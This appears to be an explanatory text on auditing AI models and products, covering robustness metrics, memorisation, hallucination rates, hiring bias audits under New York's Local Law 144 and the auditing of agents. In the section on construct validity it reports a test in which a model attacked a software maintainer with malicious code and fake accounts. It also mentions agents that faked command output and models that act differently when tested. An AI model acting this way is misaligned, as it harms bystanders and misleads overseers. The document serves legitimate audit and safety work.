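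An average score can hide a failure that affects only some people. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly could be right 98% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and only 68% of the time for the rest. An auditor can find this by testing group robustness, or measuring performance separately for different groups. The auditor has to choose the groups in advance, and may overlook one that is affected.

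Auditors now test a model's resistance to attacks by checking how it responds to dangerous requests. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The center used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that overcomes a model's training to refuse. With the jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

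The gap matters to anyone choosing between the models, but even the lower figure is not reassuring. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. The test also covered only a known technique, and attackers can invent others. Mökander and colleagues question what a robustness score of seven out of ten would mean. An auditor can avoid this problem by reporting the attacks, the number of attempts and the results separately.

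### Information security

Mökander and colleagues use "information security" narrowly to mean how hard it is to extract training data from a model. Attackers have recovered names and social security numbers from language models, and researchers have recovered training images from image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Providers can use differential privacy to limit how much a model learns from any single record, but this usually makes the model less accurate and slows training.

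The 2023 paper recommends a metric called exposure, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). It compares a sequence that was in the training data with other sequences of the same form:

exposure = log₂(number of candidate sequences) − log₂(rank of the true sequence)

Suppose the training data contained the words "the access code is" followed by nine random digits. There are one billion possible codes. The auditor calculates the probability the model assigns to each one and ranks them from most to least probable. If the true code comes first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 29.9 bits, which is the maximum for a billion candidates. At rank 1,000, the exposure would be about 19.9 bits. If the model had never seen the code, its rank would be random, and a position halfway down the list would give an exposure of one bit.

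The auditor needs the model's token probabilities and must know a sequence that was in the training data. To get such a sequence, the auditor can ask the provider to plant random codes before training begins or search the training data for rare sequences, which is one reason a model auditor needs access to that data. Scoring a billion candidates takes a lot of computing power, so an auditor may have to estimate the rank from a sample.

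High exposure is strong evidence that the model memorised a sequence, but it doesn't show that the model would reveal it to an ordinary user. Low exposure for a planted code is limited evidence that the model hasn't memorised other text, because text that appears many times in the training data is easier to memorise than a code that appears once.

Auditors can test directly whether a model has memorised a text by giving it the start of a passage and checking whether it continues word for word. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that the largest models they studied had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An average over all books would not have revealed these few, which matter most in a copyright dispute.

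Neither method covers every threat to privacy. A model can infer from what a user writes that they are ill or pregnant, even if it has memorised nothing about them. Mökander and colleagues leave this risk to application audits.

### Truthfulness

In 2023, the standard test of truthfulness was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on 38 subjects, many of them written to catch models that repeat popular misconceptions. Mökander and colleagues warned that a high score would not show that a model was truthful in a specialised field. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) partly fills that gap with a test of precise facts in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The test originally had 6,000 questions and now has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

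The model must answer from memory, without tools. It is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A second model grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply saying the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

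Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the hallucination rate as follows:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it was wrong on about 12% of all questions. It failed to give the correct answer on 21%, so its hallucination rate was 12 divided by 21, or about 57%.

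At their maximum effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4% at medium effort, although Artificial Analysis had reported 11% for it at high effort in October. An auditor who doesn't report the effort setting could make the same model look almost three times as prone to guessing.

A cautious model can have a low rate even if it knows little. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, far below that of Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest accuracy. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero, and that score would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. A hospital that wants an assistant to admit ignorance might still prefer a cautious model, but it should also look at accuracy.

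Comparisons over time need similar care. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. It then removed questions that had become too easy, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not comparable with the 51% and does not show that the newer model is worse.

Jackson and colleagues chose test questions that leading models found difficult, so the results don't predict how often a model will be wrong about everyday matters. The test also forbids the model from searching for information, which many products allow. It counts every wrong answer equally, whether the answer concerns a medicine or a programming error. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to consider both how common falsehoods are and how bad the worst ones are, but a single rate can't measure severity.

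### How much a clean test establishes

Some failures, such as giving detailed help with making a weapon, are so harmful that an auditor hopes to see none. If a model fails in this way in a proportion p of its uses, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n passes. This rate is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation of the 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three.

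After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the model's failure rate is 0.1%. That is compatible with up to 10,000 failures in ten million uses. An auditor would need three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. The bound is the highest rate the tests can't rule out, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and that the grader recognises failures. If an auditor writes 30 requests and makes 100 slight variations of each, the 3,000 results may be little more informative than 30 independent tests, and the bound could be closer to 10%. If the grader misses half of the failures at random, the bound doubles.

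Model audits often assume that results on test questions predict how a model will handle similar requests. Providers can unintentionally undermine this assumption. If a test reveals a failure and the provider trains the model to pass it, success on the same questions is weak evidence of how the model handles similar requests, so the auditor needs new questions. The assumption also doesn't hold for attackers, because they look for inputs on which the model fails. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

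### Construct validity

The rule of three deals with having too few tests, but running more tests will not help if they measure the wrong thing. Mökander and colleagues regard construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure, as the main conceptual problem for model audits.

An audit report that gives a metric such as a hallucination rate needs to include the questions, the conditions and the formula behind it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. Artificial Analysis put the rate for the same model at 51%. A gap this large almost certainly means the two organisations were measuring different things. An application developer who saw only the name of the metric could draw opposite conclusions from their figures.

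A model's answers may also be a poor guide to its behaviour. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its safeguards against cyberattacks. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when the institute asked it separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

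An auditor who had asked only about ethics would have given this model a good mark. None of the four characteristics from 2023 clearly covers what an agent does on its own initiative. The three criteria allow auditors to add this behavior because it is linked to serious harm, can carry over into products that let the model act, and can be measured with the institute's test.

Mökander and colleagues do not think auditors should wait for philosophers to agree on what truth is. Courts already use practical definitions to decide whether statements are true. The more immediate problem is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target (Goodhart's law). A provider that knows the test can train for it, or choose which version of a model to submit to a public ranking. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria, and not only check the ones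 a company has selected.

### Reviewing the training data

Model auditors also review training data, since gaps or biases in it can make a model work badly for some people. They can start with the provider's documentation of where the text came from and who wrote it. They can also use software to summarise the contents, compare the data with the population the model is meant to serve, and look for links between properties of the data and the model's behaviour.

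The main obstacle to auditing training data is its size. The rule of three applies here too. If an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen documents and finds no medical records, as many as 0.1% of all the documents could still be medical records, which would be a million in a collection of a billion. Software can search every document, but only for things someone has thought to look for.

Even a complete review of the training data would not be enough to predict how the model behaves. Mökander and colleagues point out that biased text can sometimes help a model recognise and avoid bias, if later training with human feedback teaches it to do so. Removing every offensive passage could therefore make a model worse at identifying abuse. They doubt that anyone can assemble an unbiased dataset, and expect it to be more useful for providers to disclose how they built their datasets, since this helps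 show which biases are likely.

### Why a model audit cannot settle discrimination

A model auditor can measure some causes of discrimination. For example, they can test whether a model associates nursing with women or makes more mistakes with one dialect than another. Whether these patterns amount to unjust discrimination depends on how people use the model. The association with nursing may be harmless in a story set in 1900, but it could keep a man from getting a job if an employer uses the model to rank applicants. The answer also depends on the law, which differs between countries.

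Fairness has several definitions, and they can conflict. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and that 60 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. A perfectly accurate system would select 60 and 30, so the groups' success rates would differ. If the employer instead selected 45 from each group, the rates would be equal, but the employer would reject at least 15 qualified people from the first group and select at least 15 unqualified people from the second. When the groups' qualification rates differ, no system can be perfectly accurate and also select both groups at the same rate.

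A model auditor doesn't know the job, the applicants or the country, so Mökander and colleagues leave the choice of definition to application audits. The model auditor can still report the associations and differences in error rates, so that an employer knows what to check.

### When to audit a model

The three-level proposal places the model audit after initial training and before release, when the provider can still fix problems or withhold the model. But much of the behaviour users see, including refusals, comes from further training. An audit immediately after pre-training could establish what the model has memorised, but application developers would learn little from it about how the finished version will respond to a dangerous request.

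Waiting for the finished version creates a different problem, because companies use models internally before they release them. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test, an audit just before the product launch would come too late. Companies have begun to report on internal use themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has a separate chapter on how the company deployed the two new models internally.

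Dividing the audit into stages would make more sense. The auditor could plant codes in the training data before training, test for dangerous abilities before employees start using the model widely, and repeat the important tests on the version the company intends to sell. Providers would have to admit auditors much earlier than they usually do. Evaluators who get less than a week with a model, as some did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, can run tests they have already built, but they have little time to investigate an unexpected result or check whether the tests suit the new model.

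Audit results also go out of date. The fall in GPT-6.2 Sol's coding score came with a minor update, and a developer who relied on tests of GPT-6.1 would have missed it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to be accompanied by the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For a model audit, those assumptions would include the exact version, its effort setting and the tools it could use.

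## Application audits of deployed products

An application audit addresses questions that a model audit leaves open, such as whether a model's mistakes with one dialect have caused anyone to lose or be denied a job. Mökander and colleagues split it into a functionality audit of the product's purpose and an impact audit of its effects. They would make governance and model audits compulsory for providers but use application audits more selectively, presumably because there are too many products to audit. They also warn against treating an audit as a certificate, since certification requires a predefined standard and an institution that can vouch for the process.

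### Checking what a product is for

The functionality auditor first asks whether the product's purpose is lawful and ethical. If it isn't, the product should not go on sale, however good the model is. The auditor then checks whether the purpose falls within the uses the model's provider permits and the limits model auditors have documented.

Suppose a hiring assistant reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. The model's licence allows this only if a person reviews every rejection, and a model audit has found that the model underrates CVs written in non-standard English. The auditor would read the contract, the product's instructions and its advertising, then check how employers have set the product up. The product fails if its default setting sends rejections without human review, however good its recommendations are. It also fails if the vendor has done nothing about the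 language problem.

Vendors may also overstate what a product can do. If a vendor says that the assistant predicts job performance, the auditor should ask how its scores compare with the later performance of the people hired. Proof that the assistant summarises CVs accurately would not support the claim. Even a comparison with later performance is incomplete, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

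### Measuring what it does to people

The impact auditor looks only at the product's inputs and its effects on people, and ignores its design and purpose. Before launch, the auditor can test the product in a sandbox, a closed environment that imitates real use. For example, the auditor could run the hiring assistant on last year's applications. The auditor could also submit many pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. If applicants with one kind of name consistently do better, the name must be the cause.

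Real applicants differ from test cases in ways nobody foresees, so Mökander and colleagues also require monitoring after launch. A person can review outputs at intervals, or a program can monitor them continuously and raise an alarm or intervene when they pass a set limit. Mökander and colleagues also recommend interviews, because numbers can miss part of the experience. Some applicants might find a chatbot interview so humiliating that they quit halfway, and statistics about completed applications would not include them.

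### A hiring assistant with unequal results

Suppose the assistant advances 60 of 200 applicants in one group and 42 of 200 in another. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention from US federal guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a procedure disadvantages a group.

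The auditor also needs to know whether chance could explain the gap. The usual test divides the difference between the rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of the differences that chance alone would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants combined, 102 out of 400, or 25.5%. The result is 0.09 ÷ 0.0436, or about 2.1. Statisticians conventionally treat a value above 1.96 as distinguishable from chance, because a fair procedure would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

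| Applicants per group | Advanced in each group | Impact ratio | z | 95% range for the true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 and 21 | 0.70 | 1.5 | 0.43 to 1.14 |
| 200 | 60 and 42 | 0.70 | 2.1 | 0.50 to 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 and 2,700 | 0.90 | 4.7 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

With 100 applicants per group, the same ratio is compatible with equal treatment but also with a true ratio of 0.43, so it doesn't show that the tool is fair. With 200 per group, the groups probably fare differently, but the range extends above 0.8, so the true ratio may still satisfy the four-fifths rule. The large employer in the last row satisfies the rule comfortably, yet 300 fewer people advance in the second group than in the first, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. An auditor should therefore report the counts and the range as well as the ratio.

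None of these figures proves unlawful discrimination, since the groups may differ in qualifications that the job requires. The 0.8 threshold also has weaker legal standing than it once did. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the federal guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination, because they could make an employer liable for unequal outcomes whatever its likely intent. The law firm Ogletree notes that the Act has not changed, and that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue over practices that disadvantage a group regardless of intent, known as disparate impact.

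### What New York's Local Law 144 measures

New York City began requiring audits of this kind in July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have each tool tested every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

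The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scored 0.70 would comply by publishing that number. The required audit also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, and auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The median is a poor guide when an employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, because two groups can be equally common in the upper half but very unequal in the top 5%. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

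In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They located 44 reports covering 116 audits, and 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The law compares each group with the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed one, but 54% of the audits had a ratio above one.

The data used to calculate the ratios were often worse than the arithmetic. Auditors may use invented test data when an employer has too few real applicants, but some audits that did so gave the fake applicants random scores, so their results provide no information about the tool.

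Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the employer with the 0.70 ratio pools its data with that of a larger firm, where the tool advanced 240 of 800 applicants in each group. In the pooled data, the tool advanced 300 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 282 of 1,000 in the other, which gives a ratio of 0.94. The employer could publish that ratio instead of its own 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it posted.

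Missing demographic data creates even more uncertainty, and 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group:

selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

In this formula, x is the number of unidentified applicants. If there were 50 of them in the hiring example, the second group's rate could be as low as 42 out of 250 or as high as 92 out of 250, and its impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.23. Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants were unidentified, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption. The assumption is extreme, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. When they instead assumed that unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else,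 the share fell to 28%.

### Compliance and enforcement

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) provides early evidence on compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each employer's site. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

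The study can't establish that about 95% of employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. Of 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or had nothing to report, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

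Published audits may also overrepresent favourable results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can make financial sense, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day and a published ratio of 0.70 could support a much larger discrimination claim.

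Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio, which can be consistent with only nine of the 386 ratios being low. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If the nine low ratios had been scattered at random, about half of the reports would have contained at least one.

The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Researchers had identified the 32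 companies from audits the companies had published, so neither review could show how many employers had broken the law by publishing nothing.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. DCWP officials testified that they had not received a significant number of complaints, but this is weak evidence that employers were complying. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

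DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve complaint handling and seek technical help, but did not agree to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts many of these bias audits and so would gain from stricter enforcement.

The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who is focusing on subjects including algorithmic decision-making. The extra staff could help with technical reviews, but they will still have trouble finding employers that decide the law doesn't apply to them.

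### Auditing news answers with an ordinary account

Some products are much easier to audit from outside. In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study of how chatbots answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and needed no help from the companies that made these products.

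The journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers. They checked whether the facts were right and supported by the sources, and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact and gave enough context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had major inaccuracies. After Pope Francis died, one assistant still named him as the current pope.

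Newspaper readers who saw only the 45% average would have misjudged the individual assistants, because their rates differed widely. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged roughly one in three.

The method suits this product because a journalist can see the harm, a false or unsupported statement, in the answer itself. But the broadcasters chose the questions, so the results don't show that 45% of the news answers people receive have such problems. Many answers were to the same core questions in different languages, so the 3,000 answers are less informative than 3,000 unrelated ones would be. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since AI assistants compete with them for readers. Journalists are still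 well placed to judge sourcing, and publishing the criteria lets other people check their judgement.

In a smaller test a few months earlier, BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers to 100 questions. The drop to 45% doesn't show that the assistants improved, because the later study used different questions and many more broadcasters. Companies have replaced the models behind these products since 2025, so the percentages are now mainly useful as a baseline for repeating the test.

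### Loosening supervision in stages

A medical product needs closer supervision, because the harm may appear only after a patient has followed the advice. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

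In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription. In the second, the physician can only correct it, perhaps after the patient has begun treatment. In the third, most patients get no individual check, and the sample mainly shows whether the system still works as well as before.

If 100 prescriptions contained no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. With 500 error-free prescriptions, that limit would fall to 0.6%. Such rates may be acceptable for mild skin creams but would not be for drugs with dangerous side effects, so the short list of treatments is as important to the pilot's safety as the reviews.

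A weekly check detects common new faults sooner than rare ones. Suppose physicians review 20 random prescriptions a week. If an update made 2% of prescriptions faulty, they would have a 33% chance of catching one each week, and it would take them three weeks on average. A fault affecting one prescription in a thousand would take about a year on average to find. They could improve their chances by checking more prescriptions for patients for whom mistakes matter most, such as pregnant women, since some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy.

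A physician who reads only the application and the prescription will also miss errors that appear in neither. If a patient's photograph is poor, both the system and the reviewer may mistake another condition for acne. To find these errors, the auditor would need to contact some patients weeks later and ask what happened.

Repeated checks create a statistical problem for the hiring assistant as well. An auditor who tests a fair tool every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A persistent gap would also be harder to detect from each month's applicants alone. With 100 applicants per group every six months, the auditor would find a z of 1.5 in each half-year and 2.1 for the whole year. It is therefore better to accumulate the data and set the threshold for action in advance, allowing for the number of checks.

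### Attributing harm to one product

Even a clear difference in outcomes may not come from the product under audit. In hiring, for example, an advertisement attracts certain applicants, the assistant ranks their applications, a recruiter reads some of them, and a manager conducts the interviews. Gerchick and colleagues point out that hiring often involves several connected tools as well as people, so an audit of any one of them is incomplete.

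Suppose the assistant advances the second group at 0.9 times the rate of the first, and the recruiter then selects the second group's remaining candidates at 0.85 times the first group's rate. Each step passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratios multiply, so the overall ratio is about 0.77, which fails. An auditor who looked only at the software or only at the recruiter would report no problem.

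The employer could learn more about the software's contribution by randomly sending half of the applications through the assistant and half straight to recruiters, then comparing the outcomes. Such an experiment is practical for one employer but not for effects that spread through a whole society. Mökander and colleagues give the example of researchers who have struggled to determine whether Facebook's recommendation algorithm causes political polarisation. Users choose their own friends and news sources, and they also talk to people who use other services. Mökander and colleagues suggest that legislators may have to define, case by case, which indirect effects count.

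### Toxicity and other contested harms

People disagree about whether some outputs are harmful. A word may be an insult when a stranger uses it and a friendly greeting within the group it describes. Mökander and colleagues note that judgements of toxic language differ between cultural, social and political groups. They also warn that removing toxic language from a model can suppress text written by or about marginalised people. For example, a filter that blocked every mention of a slur could stop someone from asking for advice about being called one.

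Auditors can use RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that measures how often a model continues text in a toxic way. But it relies on separate software to score toxicity, so the result also reflects that software's weaknesses. The score also can't show whether a phrase suits a particular product, which matters because a bank's chatbot needs different rules from a support forum for gay teenagers.

Mökander and colleagues would assess toxicity in applications rather than models. An auditor could ask people from the groups that use the product to rate a sample of its replies, and publish each group's ratings separately. If most members of one group find a reply degrading and everyone else finds it harmless, an average rating would hide the disagreement. The product's owner still has to decide what to allow, but the audit shows who objects to that decision.

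### When the application is an agent

An agent takes actions through tools as well as producing text, so the auditor has to examine those actions and their effects. If the hiring assistant could also search the web, send emails and edit the employer's database, it might email a candidate's current manager to ask for a reference, and so reveal that she is looking for another job. The email could be polite and accurate, and an auditor who checked only its wording would find nothing wrong. A survey of users would also miss the effect on the manager, who doesn't use the product.

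The auditor should begin by listing the agent's tools and what each allows it to do. Software that blocks emails to current employers is a stronger safeguard than a written instruction not to contact them, because the model can fail to follow the instruction. The auditor can test the agent in a sandbox with fake accounts to see whether it stays within its limits when the task becomes difficult.

Auditors also need to test whole tasks. An agent that performs each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. An early mistake can affect everything that follows. For example, if the agent confuses two candidates with the same name, it may send every later message to the wrong person.

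Afterwards, the auditor should check the mail server and the database to see what happened. The agent's account is not enough, since some agents in the Hugging Face break-in faked the output of their commands. The employer could loosen supervision in stages, as in Utah, but should keep human approval for irreversible actions, such as sending a rejection or deleting an application.

Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed audit procedure may quickly become outdated, because it is hard to predict how highly autonomous systems will fail in changing surroundings. An audit of an agent covers only the tools the agent had at the time, so connecting the agent to a payroll system later, for example, would create risks the auditor never tested.

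### Whether ordinary access is enough

Mökander and colleagues think black-box access is enough for most application audits. For legal compliance, they would rely on public information such as user instructions and what companies say about their products. The news study supports this view, because the journalists found serious problems using only consumer accounts.

The hiring assistant is harder to audit. A rejected applicant can't tell whether the software or a recruiter made the decision, or how other applicants fared. An auditor with API access could submit pairs of CVs, but could not calculate the 0.70 ratio without the employer's records of who applied and who advanced. In Local Law 144 audits, the main obstacle was often a lack of good applicant data, which access to the model's weights would not have provided.

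Functionality audits also need more than public information. If the vendor had hidden from applicants the assistant's setting for sending rejections overnight, the auditor would not find it in the user instructions and would need to see the configuration and the product's internal instructions.

Ordinary access is least adequate for detecting harm that builds up over time. An auditor of a companionship chatbot can hold test conversations with it, but cannot see whether lonely users have begun talking to it for six hours a day. That information is in the usage logs, which companies keep private, partly for the good reason that they contain intimate conversations. Mökander and colleagues' proposal depends on these logs, since they expect audits after launch to record how products behave in real use.

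An auditor can use the conversations without taking them away. The company could let the auditor examine a random sample, with names removed, on its premises, or it could run agreed calculations and hand over only the totals. If the company runs the calculations, the auditor should check some of them against the original records, because the auditor can't tell from a total whether someone has left out the worst cases.

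## How findings pass from one audit to another

The auditor of the hiring assistant knew to check for problems with non-standard English because the model's auditor had already recorded them. The three-level proposal requires several such exchanges, which the 2024 chapter maps as follows.

| From | To | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | Model audit | Training datasets, access to the model, and the provider's procedures for choosing and testing models |
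| Governance audit | Application audit | Intended and prohibited uses |
| Model audit | Governance and application audits | The model's characteristics and limitations |
| Application audit | Model audit | Output logs and data about the product's environment |
| Application audit | Governance audit | Impact reports and analyses of how the product fails |

The application auditor depends most on the other auditors. Checking whether a product stays within its permitted uses requires a written list of those uses, which the governance audit obliges the provider to produce. After launch, information flows the other way. The provider should use the product's output logs, which record its responses to users, to improve the model and correct its model card. The governance auditor then checks that the provider has a working process for handling this feedback.

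A governance finding can be badly wrong if nobody compares it with technical evidence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* gives the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and written policies for handling incidents, but it left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. An auditor who read only the policies could have given the company a good report.

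### A medical chatbot in three audits

Suppose a health insurer offers its customers a chatbot that advises them whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The chatbot runs on a model the insurer rents from a provider.

The governance auditor finds that the provider's rules permit general health advice. The provider's procedures require each new model to pass a set of medical exam questions before release, and the auditor finds from the records that staff followed these procedures.

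The model auditor gives the model written medical cases. The model judges urgency correctly in 95% of complete cases. When the auditor removes a decisive symptom, the model asks about it only 30% of the time and otherwise answers without it. This would matter little in a product for doctors who paste in full notes, so the auditor records it as a limitation and doesn't fail the model.

The application auditor confirms that the chatbot's purpose is lawful and within the provider's rules. Doctors then play patients in test conversations. The chatbot does well because doctors mention the symptoms that matter.

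All three audits are favourable, but the chatbot is dangerous. If half of real patients leave out the decisive symptom at first, and the model fails to ask for it in 70% of those cases, 35% of urgent conversations will produce advice based on incomplete information. The model auditor knows how often the model asks, but only a study of the insurer's customers can show what share of them omit a symptom.

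The model auditor's report on limitations should include the warning. An application auditor who had read it would have tested the chatbot with people without medical training. The insurer could then have made the chatbot ask a fixed list of questions before giving advice. If the insurer discovered the problem only after launch, the provider should use the insurer's logs to add incomplete cases to its tests, and the next governance auditor should check that it did.

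Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found experimental evidence of this kind of failure in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than the control group.

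Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations and found that in 16, the user began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers.

The usual tests did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while the people using it scored below 20%. Patients simulated by another language model also did better than real people. The participants only imagined having the symptoms, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, so the figures may not apply to current chatbots. They are still a good reason to test current chatbots on ordinary users.

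### Where the chain breaks

The insurer's auditor may never see the warning, because companies usually keep full governance reports private. Mökander and colleagues want application audits published at least in summary, so findings may pass more easily from the insurer to the provider than from the provider to the insurer. A public summary of the kind Brundage and colleagues accept could fairly describe the model as suitable for general health advice but omit how rarely the model asks about missing symptoms.

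A provider has good reason to keep secret a phrasing that defeats the model's safeguards, but not the fact that the model asks too few follow-up questions. It could send every customer a separate list of the model's limitations, under a nondisclosure agreement where necessary.

The warning may also describe a different version of the model than the insurer uses. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* rates model findings as the quickest to go out of date and governance findings as the slowest. It also cites an interval of about 110 days between major model releases. At that pace, a provider would release about three new models between annual governance audits. The provider should therefore tell customers when its list of limitations no longer applies.

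The right document may reach the right person without anyone being required to act on it. Governance auditors can only recommend changes, and Mökander and colleagues leave how to ensure action after an audit outside the scope of their proposal. The insurer could send its logs to the provider and hear nothing more. A governance auditor could check for this problem by taking a random sample of customers' reports and tracing what the provider did about each one.

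The 2024 chapter suggests that providers could use contracts to require customers to have their products audited as a condition of using the model, although some customers might leave. Such a contract would give the provider power over the insurer but would not force the provider to fix its model.

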